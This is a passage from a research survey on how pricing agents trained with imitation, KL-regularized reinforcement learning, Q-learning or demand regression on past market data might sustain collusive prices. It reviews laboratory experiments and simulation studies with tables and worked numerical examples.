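The original theorem also depends on firms having identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) showed in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that with even the slightest difference in costs, every output level that firms might share recurs in the long run. But when they tested this in the laboratory, perfect competition still predicted the results well.

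### Short experiments with people

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, had 120 participants run firms in groups of four for 40 rounds, and varied what participants knew about the market and their rivals. Total output in a group would be 49.5 under collusion, 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 under perfect competition.

| Knowledge of demand and costs | Information about rivals | Average total output, last 35 rounds |
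|---|---|---|
| Full | Combined output | 84.3 |
| Full | Each rival's output and profit | 90.7 |
| Rough description | Each rival's output and profit | 105.1 |
| None | None | 102.1 |
| None | Each rival's output and profit | 146.7 |

The first two rows give the cleanest test of imitation. Everyone in both treatments understood the market, but participants who saw each rival's output and profit produced more. The 105.1 in the third row is consistent with Vega-Redondo's model, but ignorance of the market probably explains part of it, since participants who knew nothing about their rivals produced almost as much. No group managed to collude. Apesteguia and colleagues (2003) count an experiment by Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002) as further support for Vega-Redondo's model.

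*Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* also covers price-setting markets, and reports more competition when firms see rivals' individual actions and profits than when they see only averages. Stigler's argument implies that this information should reduce competition, because firms that can observe each other can detect price cuts more easily.

Apesteguia and colleagues ran an experiment with 162 participants to test whether it matters whom people copy. Participants played in groups of three for 60 rounds without knowing how their choices determined their profits, and the software reshuffled the groups after every round. The collusive output was 20 per firm, the Nash equilibrium was 30 and the perfectly competitive level was 40.

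Participants who saw the choices and profits of their direct rivals produced 33.6 on average in the last 30 rounds. Those who saw the choices and profits of people in the same role in other groups produced 30.7, and those who saw both produced 32.3. The theory predicts this order, because hurting one's rivals looks like a gain only in comparison with those rivals. To someone in another group, a firm that leaves the Nash equilibrium looks less profitable. But the effect was much smaller than the theory predicts, and between 27 and 42 percent of choices copied nothing that the participant had just observed.

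### What happened after 1,200 rounds

These experiments may have ended too early. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) shortened each round to four seconds so that 72 participants could play 1,200 rounds in groups of two or three. Participants saw everyone's output and profit but did not know the profit formula.

In the two-firm markets, each unit cost 10 to make and the Nash price was 20. The median price was 14 in the first 50 rounds, in line with earlier experiments, but 107 in the last 400. With three firms, where the Nash price was 15, the median price rose from 12.5 to 18.7.

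Friedman and colleagues traced the change to what participants copied. At first, participants moved towards the highest output, which was also the most profitable. Later they matched their rivals' average output, regardless of its profit. Matching punishes a firm that expands and rewards one that cuts back, so it can sustain high prices even among people who, like these participants, never learn their best response. When the researchers gave them new opponents after 400 rounds, participants started more cautiously but reached collusive prices much faster than the first time, which suggests they applied what they had learned.

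This result depends on the number of firms. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran 1,200 rounds with a different demand formula. Their two-firm markets again became fairly collusive, averaging a price of 41 in the last 400 rounds against a Nash price of 34. With four firms, the average price was only 12, well below the Nash price of 20.8. One four-firm market came close to the collusive output for a while, then returned to the Nash level. The experiment had only six markets of each size, but the difference between two and four firms was large.

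### What a pricing agent copies

An imitation prior usually lacks the pull towards perfect competition that Vega-Redondo's rule creates, because behaviour cloning weights a price by how often sellers charged it, regardless of what it earned them. If the four firms produced 10 in most recorded rounds and one of them occasionally tried 11, a clone would mostly produce 10, even though the firm that tried 11 out-earned its rivals each time.

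The nearest human equivalent is imitating the average, which Huck and colleagues also found. Participants who fully understood the market and could see each rival's profit gave more weight to the average than to the most profitable firm, while those who knew less about demand and costs mainly copied the most profitable firm. If every firm imitates the average, output can never leave its starting range. In the two-shop town, this keeps the price at 1.70.

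A developer might not be able to build an agent that imitates the most profitable firm, because that rule requires each rival's profit, which a log of posted prices doesn't contain. The log is enough to build an agent that matches its rivals' prices.

If a developer uses profit data to train an agent only on the most successful sellers, the prices it learns depend on which sellers the developer compares. Within one market and one round, the most successful sellers are usually those that undercut the others, so the agent would learn to price low. But if the developer pools records from many towns or years, the highest profits come from places where everyone charged a lot. In the four-firm example, colluding firms earn 450 each and firms at the Nash equilibrium earn 337.5, so the agent would learn from the colluders.

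A strong KL penalty also makes the mistakes assumed in Vega-Redondo's theorem rare. Even if one agent did cut its price, a cloned rival wouldn't necessarily copy the cut just because it was profitable.

The period the training records cover could also matter. In the first 50 rounds of Friedman and colleagues' two-firm markets, a clone's training data would show people chasing the highest output at prices below the Nash level. A clone trained on the last 400 rounds would instead learn from people matching each other at prices several times the Nash level, so it could start with a habit that took the participants hundreds of rounds to learn.

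## Experiments with agents held close to human behaviour

An agent may lose a habit it copied once it also pursues a reward. AI researchers have combined imitation with reward-seeking in many experiments, mostly to build agents that can drive or play games with people. Agents that learn only by playing against copies of themselves (self-play) often settle on habits that people don't share. Training them on a sample of human behaviour as well can correct this, and the same mechanism could lead a new pricing agent to keep old prices.

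### How a few observations can decide the convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treated a convention as one of several equilibria that a group might have settled on. Self-play can reach any of them, including ones that conflict with the convention of the group the agent will later join. To address this, they trained agents both to earn rewards and to give high probability to a few actions recorded in that group.

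In a traffic game, ten agents crossed a grid, earning 1 for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and on the right. Twenty recorded actions, two per agent, were enough to steer training to the group's convention. A clone trained on the same 20 actions drove badly because it had too little data to learn anything else about driving.

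In the second game, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to direct a listener to one of three landmarks, which allows at least 6,840 incompatible languages. Pairs trained separately couldn't communicate, but a fairly small sample of play solved the problem. Cloning alone worked for the speaker, who only has to match landmarks to symbols, but not for the listener.

The third game is the closest to a market because one of its conventions has a higher reward than the other. Two players each get 5 if they reach a stag together and nothing if they reach it alone. A plant gives 1 to whoever reaches it. Self-play led to joint hunting in none of the runs, because hunting isn't worthwhile while the partner is still bad at it. Agents given a moderate number of observations from hunters often learned to hunt.

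Lerer and Peysakhovich had to create those hunters by training them in a version of the game where plants were worth nothing. The new agents then adopted the convention under the normal rewards, although self-play under those rewards had never produced it. A pricing agent might similarly learn a price level that only a cartel could have established, long after the cartel has ended. But a hunter has no reason to abandon a partner who is hunting, whereas a seller can gain by undercutting a rival who charges a high price. Lerer and Peysakhovich left games with partly conflicting incentives to future work.

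They also proved a general result for games in which a player's best reply moves closer to a convention as the partner's behaviour does. The result covers players who start from behaviour corrected to match the data and then take turns choosing best replies. Such players reach the recorded convention from every starting point that would have led there without the correction. With the right observations, they also reach it from some other starting points. Prices in the two-shop town move together in a similar way, but a single round of that market has only one equilibrium, so the data could only select among ways of reacting to the rival over time.

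In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a later study of driving, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a clone on only 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a new driver through about 60 years of simulated self-play, with a KL penalty for diverging from the clone. In traffic replayed from human recordings, the new driver caused a collision in 0.7 percent of test scenarios, compared with 2.1 percent for a driver trained without human data. Using 30 hours of human data instead brought no further reduction.

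A developer might therefore need only a short price record to pass on a convention, provided prices varied enough to show how sellers respond to a price cut. But the replayed cars couldn't react to the new driver, so that part of the experiment didn't test how other drivers would respond if the new one broke the convention.

### Playing strength and human likeness in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need each other's help to win it. In the version that most researchers use, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves, much as sellers can signal through prices.

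Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on recorded human games and used it as the anchor while their agent searched for its next move. With λ fixed at 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weak pull towards the clone, at λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent higher than an agent that searched without a penalty and was about 6 percent better at predicting human moves. In chess, adding search to a clone of fairly strong players raised its accuracy at predicting their moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent.

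In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the single λ with a range of values. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumed that some players stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue points. It chose its own moves using a λ at the low end of the range. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 people.

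| Agent | Use of human games in training | Score against other agents | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty, with λ as low as 0.0001 | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty, with λ no lower than 0.01 | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | Learned the best reply to human clones | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Started as a clone, then no penalty | 15% | Not entered |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

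The scores against people have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the tournament alone doesn't show whether Diplodocus is stronger than BRBot. The comparison with DNVI is more informative about pricing. DNVI started from human play and then trained without a penalty. Its behaviour diverged from that of people as training went on, and it did little better than an agent that had never seen a human game. Jacob and colleagues mention an earlier project in which cooperation broke down after a clone of human play was trained to seek reward.

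A pricing agent that only starts from old behaviour may likewise lose it, while one penalised for departing from that behaviour is more likely to keep it. But the Diplomacy agents can't show what happens after the penalty ends, because Diplodocus kept a small penalty even in the tournament.

BRBot trains like a firm that expects its rivals to keep behaving as they always have. Whether such a firm learns to undercut depends on whether the clones in its simulator retaliate.

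Researchers have also used human anchors in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports two large experiments with people, in which an anchored agent did better than one trained as the best reply to a plain clone. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) aimed to build human-like test partners. They cloned players from more than 147,000 games. Because cloning alone works poorly in unfamiliar situations, they then trained the clones further, with a penalty for departing from human play.

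Dizdarević and colleagues, like Cornelisse and colleagues, measured the divergence in the opposite direction from Jacob and colleagues, weighting it by the prior's probabilities instead of the agent's. Jacob and colleagues didn't find the exact form critical in their games, but it could matter for prices that nobody on record has charged. In the earlier example of two sellers in a single round, with a prior that never prices low and λ = 1, the agent never prices low under Jacob and colleagues' penalty but prices low three quarters of the time under the reversed one. This is because the reversed penalty applies to dropping recorded prices but not to adding new ones.

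### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Gemp and colleagues came closest to a test of lock-in. They reduced the penalty almost to zero and measured how much a player could gain by abandoning the resulting strategy. Their game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a player that defects alone earns 1 and its partner nothing. Subtracting 2 from each payoff in the earlier two-seller example and dividing by 12 gives the same numbers, so cooperating corresponds to the high price and defecting to the low one.

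The human data came from a laboratory experiment by Romero and Rosokha (2023). Gemp and colleagues summarised the data as four probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They penalised both players for departing from the long-run pattern of human play, and reduced the penalty's weight by a factor of ten at each step. The settings list a minimum weight of 0.01, so the penalty became very small but may not have disappeared.

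The table gives the probability of cooperating after each outcome. For the last column, Gemp and colleagues used no human data. They rewarded the players for varied behaviour and phased that reward out in the same way.

| Previous round | People | Learned with human data | Learned without human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Only the other player defected | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
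| Only the player itself defected | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Both defected | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| **Average payoff per round** | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

After the other player defects, the learned strategy defects 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for people, so it still retaliates, but less often. The average payoff rises slightly, from 0.46 to 0.48. Rescaled like the profit index, so that 0 is constant defection and 1 is constant cooperation, it rises from 0.38 to 0.44.

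Gemp and colleagues report that a player could gain at most 0.00014 by deviating from the learned strategy, and 0.47 by deviating from the human one. Given the probabilities in the table, the best reply to the human strategy earns about 0.51 a round, only 0.05 more than playing as people did, so the 0.47 can't be a gain per round. Even so, deviating from the human strategy brings a clear gain, while deviating from the learned one brings almost none.

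That best reply is to cooperate in every round. Constant defection would earn only 0.44, so people retaliated more than was needed to deter it, and a player facing them did better by cooperating more. So when the penalty shrank, agents pursuing reward raised their share of cooperative choices from about 37 to 44 percent. If the players had been sellers, buyers would have faced the high price more often once the agents were free to optimise.

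The learned strategy only barely meets the definition of lock-in. A player that defects gains 1/3 immediately, then loses about the same amount over the following rounds because the other player cooperates less. Defecting therefore does not raise its total payoff, and barely lowers it. In the earlier two-seller example, by contrast, undercutting a rival that retaliates forever cost a seller 12, three times its first-round gain. Because the player here is nearly indifferent, the small remaining penalty matters more. Even a weak penalty can keep a player on its current strategy when no alternative has a higher payoff.

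The incentive to defect also depends on how much an agent values future payoffs. Gemp and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.8, the later losses from defecting against this strategy would be only about four fifths of the immediate gain, so defecting would be worthwhile.

### Did the human data select the equilibrium?

The last column of the table makes it hard to attribute the high payoff to the human data. Without any human data, the same method found an equilibrium with a payoff of 0.47, and two other methods ended in constant defection and a payoff of 0.33. The level of cooperation therefore depended heavily on the method, while the human data mainly affected how the players reacted to each other. A player that had defected alone returned to cooperation with probability 0.66 without the human data, but adding the data lowered this to 0.47, close to the 0.45 for people.

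A sharper test would anchor the same method to two groups of people, one mostly cooperative and one mostly not, and see whether the resulting agents behave differently. Agents passed a test of this kind in the traffic and hunting games, where those with the data reached conventions that self-play reached only by chance or not at all, but those games offered no temptation to defect.

The method of Gemp and colleagues also differs from competition between firms. A central procedure was given the rules of the game and adjusted both players' strategies together until neither player could gain much by deviating. The result shows that an equilibrium exists close to human behaviour, but two sellers that learn separately, each from its own profits, might not find it. A vendor that trains agents for both sellers in one simulator would be closer to the experiment.

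The data were also unusually informative. If two players follow the human strategy, each of the four situations occurs in at least 15 percent of rounds, so the data include many examples of retaliation. Data from a stable market may cover only the situation in which both prices are high.

More data of the same kind wouldn't fill that gap. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) proved that in some games a copied strategy can remain exploitable even if the dataset is unlimited and the recorded players were in equilibrium. This happens when a profitable deviation leads to situations that the data never show. Their main results concern games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, unlike a market, but a clone of calm sellers has the same problem with missing situations. Freihaut and colleagues avoid it by asking the recorded players what they would do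 in those situations, which for a developer would mean asking the old sellers how they would have responded to a price cut.

### From useful conventions to harmful ones

Driving on the agreed side of the road is a convention that benefits everyone on it. A market convention may instead benefit sellers at the expense of buyers, who are not players in the game and whose losses don't count in any agent's reward. Gemp and colleagues count the rise from 0.46 to 0.48 as higher welfare, which is correct when only the two players are affected. If the players were two sellers, the same rise could come from overcharging buyers.

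Human data could also remove an obstacle to collusion between agents from different developers. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* found that self-learning pricing agents that colluded in training stopped colluding in a new environment, because they had adapted too closely to the rival they trained with. Self-play agents in driving and Hanabi also do worse with unfamiliar partners, and keeping them close to human behaviour reduces this problem. If several developers kept their pricing agents close to the behaviour recorded in the same market data, the agents might start out reacting to price changes in similar ways, even though they had never trained together.

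No preprint appears to report an experiment that penalised pricing agents in training for departing from the conduct of real incumbents. *An Imitation Learning Based Algorithm Enabling Priori Knowledge Transfer* (2023) is close in subject, as it uses imitation learning to estimate equilibria in electricity markets. Frick leaves the comparison of simulated learning with observed pricing to future research.

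A direct test could use two sets of real price records, one from a market known to have been competitive and one from a market where sellers overcharged. Two groups of agents would each train with a penalty for departing from one of the records, and compete in the same simulated market. The researchers would then set the penalty's weight, λ, to zero, let the agents go on learning, and force one of them to cut its price. Lower prices in both groups would count against lock-in. If only the agents trained on the overcharging sellers kept their prices high, and cutting prices wasn't profitable, that would show that the training record determined which equilibrium the agents reached.

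## Simulations of self-learning pricing algorithms

In most pricing simulations, the agents start without records of past prices and learn only from their own profits, not by copying other sellers. Researchers can watch the agents develop behaviors such as retaliation, then move them to a new market and see which behaviors still work. An agent that copies existing sellers would depend on the same kinds of behavior.

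### How Q-learning sets a price

Most of these studies use Q-learning, a method that fills in a table by trial and error. The table has a row for each situation and a column for each price. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and then choosing the price with the highest Q-value in every later round.

In the earlier example, two sellers earn 10 each if both price high and 6 each if both price low, while one that undercuts earns 14 and leaves its rival with 2. If the agents remember only the last round's prices, each table has four rows and two columns. In every round, an agent looks up the row for the last pair of prices and usually charges the price with the highest value. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, to keep experimenting. Once it sees its profit, it revises the entry it has just used:

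new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how far one round's experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor.

Calvano and colleagues set each starting value to what that price would earn forever against a rival that prices at random. In the example, with δ at 0.8, this gives 30 for the high price and 50 for the low price in every row. Suppose both sellers priced high in the last round, and the agent now undercuts while its rival stays high. The agent earns 14 and the best value in the next row is 50, so the new estimate is 14 + 0.8 × 50 = 54. With α at 0.15, the entry for undercutting rises from 50 to 50.6.

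If the rival retaliates in the next round, the agent earns only 6. This lowers an entry in the next row from 50 to 49.4 but leaves the entry for undercutting unchanged. That entry doesn't reflect any of this loss until the agent undercuts again, so the agent has to undercut and be punished many times to learn that undercutting doesn't pay.

### The founding study

Calvano and colleagues let their agents choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each agent therefore has a table with 225 rows and 3,375 entries, and it revises one entry per round. In the setting they examined most closely, each agent picked prices at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2 percent of the time after a million, and until then it was learning about a rival whose behavior kept changing.

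They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session when neither agent's top-rated price had changed in any row for 100,000 rounds. No theorem guarantees that two Q-learners will settle, but nearly all of them did. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average profit index Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. The researchers then varied the market:

| Market | Average Δ |
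|---|---|
| Two firms (main setting) | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Two firms, one with half the other's cost | 0.76 |
| Two firms with short-sighted agents (δ = 0.35) | 0.16 |

The last row matters most for interpreting the results. Agents that give little weight to the future have little to lose from retaliation, and their prices were close to competitive. (The coarse price grid alone can produce a Δ of about 0.12.) Agents with no memory of past prices can't retaliate, and they also earned only slightly more than competitive profits.

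Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price to the level that was most profitable for a single round. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. In most cases, prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the first agent's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

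### Whether the reaction is a punishment

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts. They pointed out that after a small forced cut, both agents set even lower prices before raising them again, which wouldn't happen if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to raise its price, the rival still cut its own, from 1.78 to about 1.51. The rival's price cut is therefore not specific to cheating, and neither is the later return to earlier prices. With learning switched off, 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents reached the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 possible situations, whatever had caused the disturbance. Even pairs using untrained tables of random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs.

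An indiscriminate reaction can still deter brief price cuts. Here, a one-round cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of the pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards. But in this test the agent returns to its old strategy after one round, which a profit-seeking seller need not do. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible strategy against each agent's partner, and it raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average.

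That figure is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which agents gave up an average of only 0.2 percent by not playing the best reply to their partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original measure counted only single price changes. Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the full best reply, so the disagreement is unresolved. Training may explain part of the gap, since the gain fell to 10.4 percent in five pairs that trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study.

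Other evidence supports the sceptics. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each agent with a programmed rival that priced high until undercut and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the agents had undercut it. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) trained Q-learners in pairs, froze their strategies and let deep-learning newcomers compete against them. The newcomers settled on prices near 1.60, while the Q-learners stayed at about 1.75 to 1.80. At prices of 1.60 and 1.80, the newcomer earns 0.363 a round. The Q-learner earns 0.218, slightly less than it would under competition. Effective retaliation would have made this undercutting unprofitable.

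Banerjee reports a more conventional pattern in agents that use a neural network in place of the table. They charged 1.65 on average and lowered or raised their prices when the rival did. However, they chose among moves defined relative to the rival's current price, such as matching it or going one step below, so an agent that always matched would show the same pattern without having learned to punish its rival. Matching can also keep prices high, and in Banerjee's market a forced cut of three price steps was unprofitable.

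Q-learners react to price cuts in a way that makes a brief cut costly. But a rival that searches well can usually find a strategy that earns more than staying at the high price. Most of these high prices therefore fail the strict test for lock-in, although they can last if both agents stop experimenting.

### How starting values shape the outcome

The starting values in a Q-learner's table can determine which price it settles on. Suppose both agents in the two-seller example start with zeros everywhere and have stopped experimenting. If they have just priced high and do so again, the value of the high price rises to 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, while the value of the low price stays at zero. They will then price high forever without learning that undercutting would earn 14. If they begin with low prices instead, the value of the low price rises to 0.9 and they keep pricing low.

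Chica and colleagues describe this trap and proved that agents can fall into it even if they experiment for a while. When the agents' tables start with zeros, there is always some chance that every firm picks the same high price in every experimental round. Less exploration, faster learning and higher profits at that price all raise the proof's lower bound on the probability of getting stuck. For two firms with 15 prices, however, that bound is never more than 1 in 50,625. It covers only one of the ways to get stuck, so it shows that the trap exists but doesn't estimate how common it is. Chica and colleagues also proved that the starting values in a randomly filled table can determine the outcome, but only if the agents learn very little before they stop experimenting.

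Higher starting values can instead lead agents to try the high price. If every entry starts at 50, the value of both sellers charging the high price forever, a round of low prices is worth only 6 + 0.8 × 50 = 46. The agent's estimate for the low price therefore falls, and it tries the high one. A round in which both charge the high price is worth exactly 50, so neither agent has a reason to switch. If every entry starts at 30, the value of permanent competition, a round of low prices is worth exactly 30 and the agents can keep charging the low price.

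*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) found a similar difference in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. The researchers rescaled the tables of trained agents so that the highest values matched either permanent collusion or a less favourable outcome. When firms could also choose agents with the lower values, the equilibrium shifted towards cautious strategies and profits fell.

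Past prices can also influence a new agent through its starting values. If a developer filled the agent's table using profits from a market where firms overcharged, the agent would start with optimistic estimates. It would then treat competitive profits as too low and keep searching for higher ones, even though the table contains no instruction to collude.

### Meeting an unfamiliar rival

Agents that learn together may learn pricing strategies that work only with each other. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained agents with new partners. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It partly recovered as the agents kept learning, but only after tens of thousands of rounds.

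*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* tested agents whose strategies were fixed, as they might be if a firm trained an agent offline and then deployed it. In training, Δ was between 0.70 and 0.87. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs that differed only in their random numbers, and profits fell to about the competitive level. Running the agents for longer made no difference. When the new rival also had different costs from the training partner, Δ was on average 72 percent lower than in training.

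The collapse happens because agents can sustain the same price through many different patterns of reaction. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* describes two pairs that charged the same high price but reacted differently to a forced price cut. When two such pairs swapped partners, none of the resulting prices matched the old high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same across 2,000 random re-pairings, where the average price dropped from 67 to 13 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels, or from about 1.78 to 1.53. The drop was no smaller when the re-paired agents came from pairs that had settled at the same price.

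They trace the problem to how Q-learners gather experience. As experimentation fades, a pair of agents visits only a few rows of the table, so most other rows hold early or poorly tested values. A new partner soon pushes the agent into those rows. A finer price grid makes the table larger, so the same amount of experience leaves each entry less tested. With 200 prices instead of 15, even agents that had trained together raised prices only 23 percent of the way to the monopoly level.

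*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* found one setup in which high prices persisted when agents were paired with new partners. When each agent could see only its own last price, its results with a new partner were almost the same as in training, including the high profits that some of these agents had reached. The prices persist because the agents don't respond to each other. But this also means they can't retaliate, so they are vulnerable to any rival that learns to undercut them.

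Agents that keep learning may recover faster than the early studies suggested. Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of agents, then matched agents from different pairs for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at the 15-minute intervals Amazon's repricing tool uses. They modeled the firms' choices of agent and learning speed as a game. In one equilibrium, both firms chose fast learners that had colluded in training, and Δ reached about 0.7. In another, firms mixed faster and slower learners, and Δ was about 0.5.

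Little of that recovery seems to depend on what the agents had learned with their old partners. Fast learners that began with random strategies reached about 0.65 against each other, though most trained agents could exploit them. The difference in firms' costs mattered more. When one firm's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, the lower-cost firm did better by competing, and the high prices disappeared. Calvano and colleagues had found high profits with a much larger cost gap, but their agents had trained together, and neither firm could switch to a different agent.

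### Deep-learning algorithms

Deep-learning algorithms learn faster than Q-learning because they replace its table with a neural network, so experience with one price also changes the estimates for similar prices. Deng and colleagues compared two of them with Q-learning. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each price, as Q-learning does, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the pricing strategy directly in small steps. Each algorithm played against a copy of itself that began with the same settings but learned separately.

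| Algorithm | Δ with differentiated products | Δ with identical products | Δ with identical products and limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | about 0 | about 0 | 0.34 |
| DQN | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Q-learning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the differentiated market, which Calvano and colleagues also used, the deep-learning agents came close to the competitive outcome within 100,000 rounds, while Q-learners stayed well above it even with ten times as many. This ranking doesn't always hold. In Deng, Schiffer and Bichler's earlier *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), every deep-learning algorithm they tried reached high prices in the market with limited capacity, and results in the differentiated market were mixed.

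Frick obtained high prices with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns a strategy and its value together. After 50,000 rounds, Δ averaged about 0.30, with individual runs between 0.10 and 0.60. Agents that chose prices at random from the permitted range would have reached 0.40, so the average is weak evidence of collusion. Forced price cuts provide better evidence, since 36 percent of them were unprofitable because the rival retaliated. Most of the other cuts produced tiny gains, typically a few hundredths of a percent.

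In one representative run, the agents gradually returned to the high price after small price cuts, but a large cut moved both of them permanently to the competitive price. An agent trained to imitate them using only data from small cuts would not learn how they respond to large ones.

Frick also ran PPO and saw Δ rise above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, while Deng and colleagues found a Δ close to zero with PPO in the same market. A firm therefore can't tell whether an algorithm will compete just from knowing which one it is. Frick's PPO agents priced high whatever their rival did, so a rival that discovered this could undercut them without triggering a price cut. The runs by Deng and colleagues were 20 times as long, which may have given the agents time to discover this, but the two studies also differed in their settings.

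### Agents that are not strangers

These results suggest that an agent trained to copy a seller who colluded with one rival usually won't collude with another. But the agent may face the original rival. In the two-shop town, the surviving shop spent years reacting to the one that closed. An agent that faithfully copied the closed shop's reactions would restore the way the two shops responded to each other, including whatever retaliation had kept the price at 1.70.

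The price log may not contain enough data for such a faithful copy. About 60 percent of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained settled at constant prices. If the log of such a pair began after the agents had settled, it would cover only one of the 225 rows. The clone's other rows would be guesses, as they would for any market with stable prices.

Firms that buy agents from the same vendor may not need a log. When Luo and colleagues paired agents that had trained together, or that had started from the same random strategy, Δ exceeded 0.8 with little or no further learning. Luo and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat reaching a high Δ this quickly as a possible sign of earlier coordination.

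*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) helps explain why identical starting values can be enough for collusion. It considers two Q-learners that never experiment. Each initially values every price at its average profit against all the prices a rival might charge. Because their values are identical, the agents always choose the same price, so neither can gain by undercutting the other. The price they choose first earns less than expected because both charge it, so its value falls. For certain payoffs, both agents then switch at the same time and settle on a price that earns them more.

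Training on the same market record could give two firms' agents a similar head start, but it could be weaker if each agent copied a different seller, experimented on its own or faced different costs.

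## Algorithms that learn demand from past prices

Learning from a market's past prices can raise prices even if the new agent doesn't copy anyone's pricing. An agent that estimates demand from those prices may underestimate how sensitive buyers are to price, and so overcharge by mistake. This can happen without any threat of retaliation, and even if the agent doesn't account for having a rival.

### What the regression leaves out

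Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2p + r units a round, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A shop earns the most by charging (10 + r)/4, so the competitive price, at which both shops do this, is 3.33. The joint monopoly price is 5.

Now suppose the two prices have always moved together, perhaps because both shops followed the manufacturer's recommended price. Whenever a shop raised its price by 1, it lost two units of sales because of its own increase but gained one because of its rival's. A regression of the shop's sales on its own price therefore estimates demand as 10 − p. Revenue of p(10 − p) is highest at 5, so the shop sets its price at 5, which is the joint monopoly price.

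Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and they call a model that omits a relevant variable misspecified. It can happen even if the recorded prices were not high. If they had moved together between 3.00 and 3.60, the regression would still recommend 5, whereas a clone would stay in that range.

At a price of 5, each shop sells 5 units, exactly as the regression predicted, so neither has a reason to suspect a mistake. But a shop that cut its price to 3.75 while its rival stayed at 5 would earn 28.1 instead of 25. The high price is therefore not locked in under the strict definition, and it lasts only until one of the shops discovers that a lower price would earn more.

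Prices usually move together only in part. If the rival's price tends to rise by k in the data when the shop's own price rises by 1, the regression estimates that each increase of 1 in the shop's price reduces its sales by 2 − k units. At a common price p, each shop sells 10 − p units, and the price looks optimal when 10 − p = (2 − k)p, which gives p = 10/(3 − k).

| k | Estimated loss of sales per price increase of 1 | Resulting price | Profit per shop | Δ |
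|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.86 | 20.4 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 23.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.00 | 24.0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 1 |

### Prices that confirm themselves

Some pricing specialists had suggested that a model that leaves out rivals might still account for competition, because its data came from a competitive market. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, examined this idea for two sellers who each estimate demand from their own prices and sales. Prices could end at the competitive level, the joint monopoly level, or many other levels that varied with the starting conditions. The outcome depended on what the sellers knew at the start and how they estimated demand.

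A record of three rounds is enough to show how a price can sustain itself:

| Round | Price, shop A | Price, shop B | Sales, shop A | Sales, shop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

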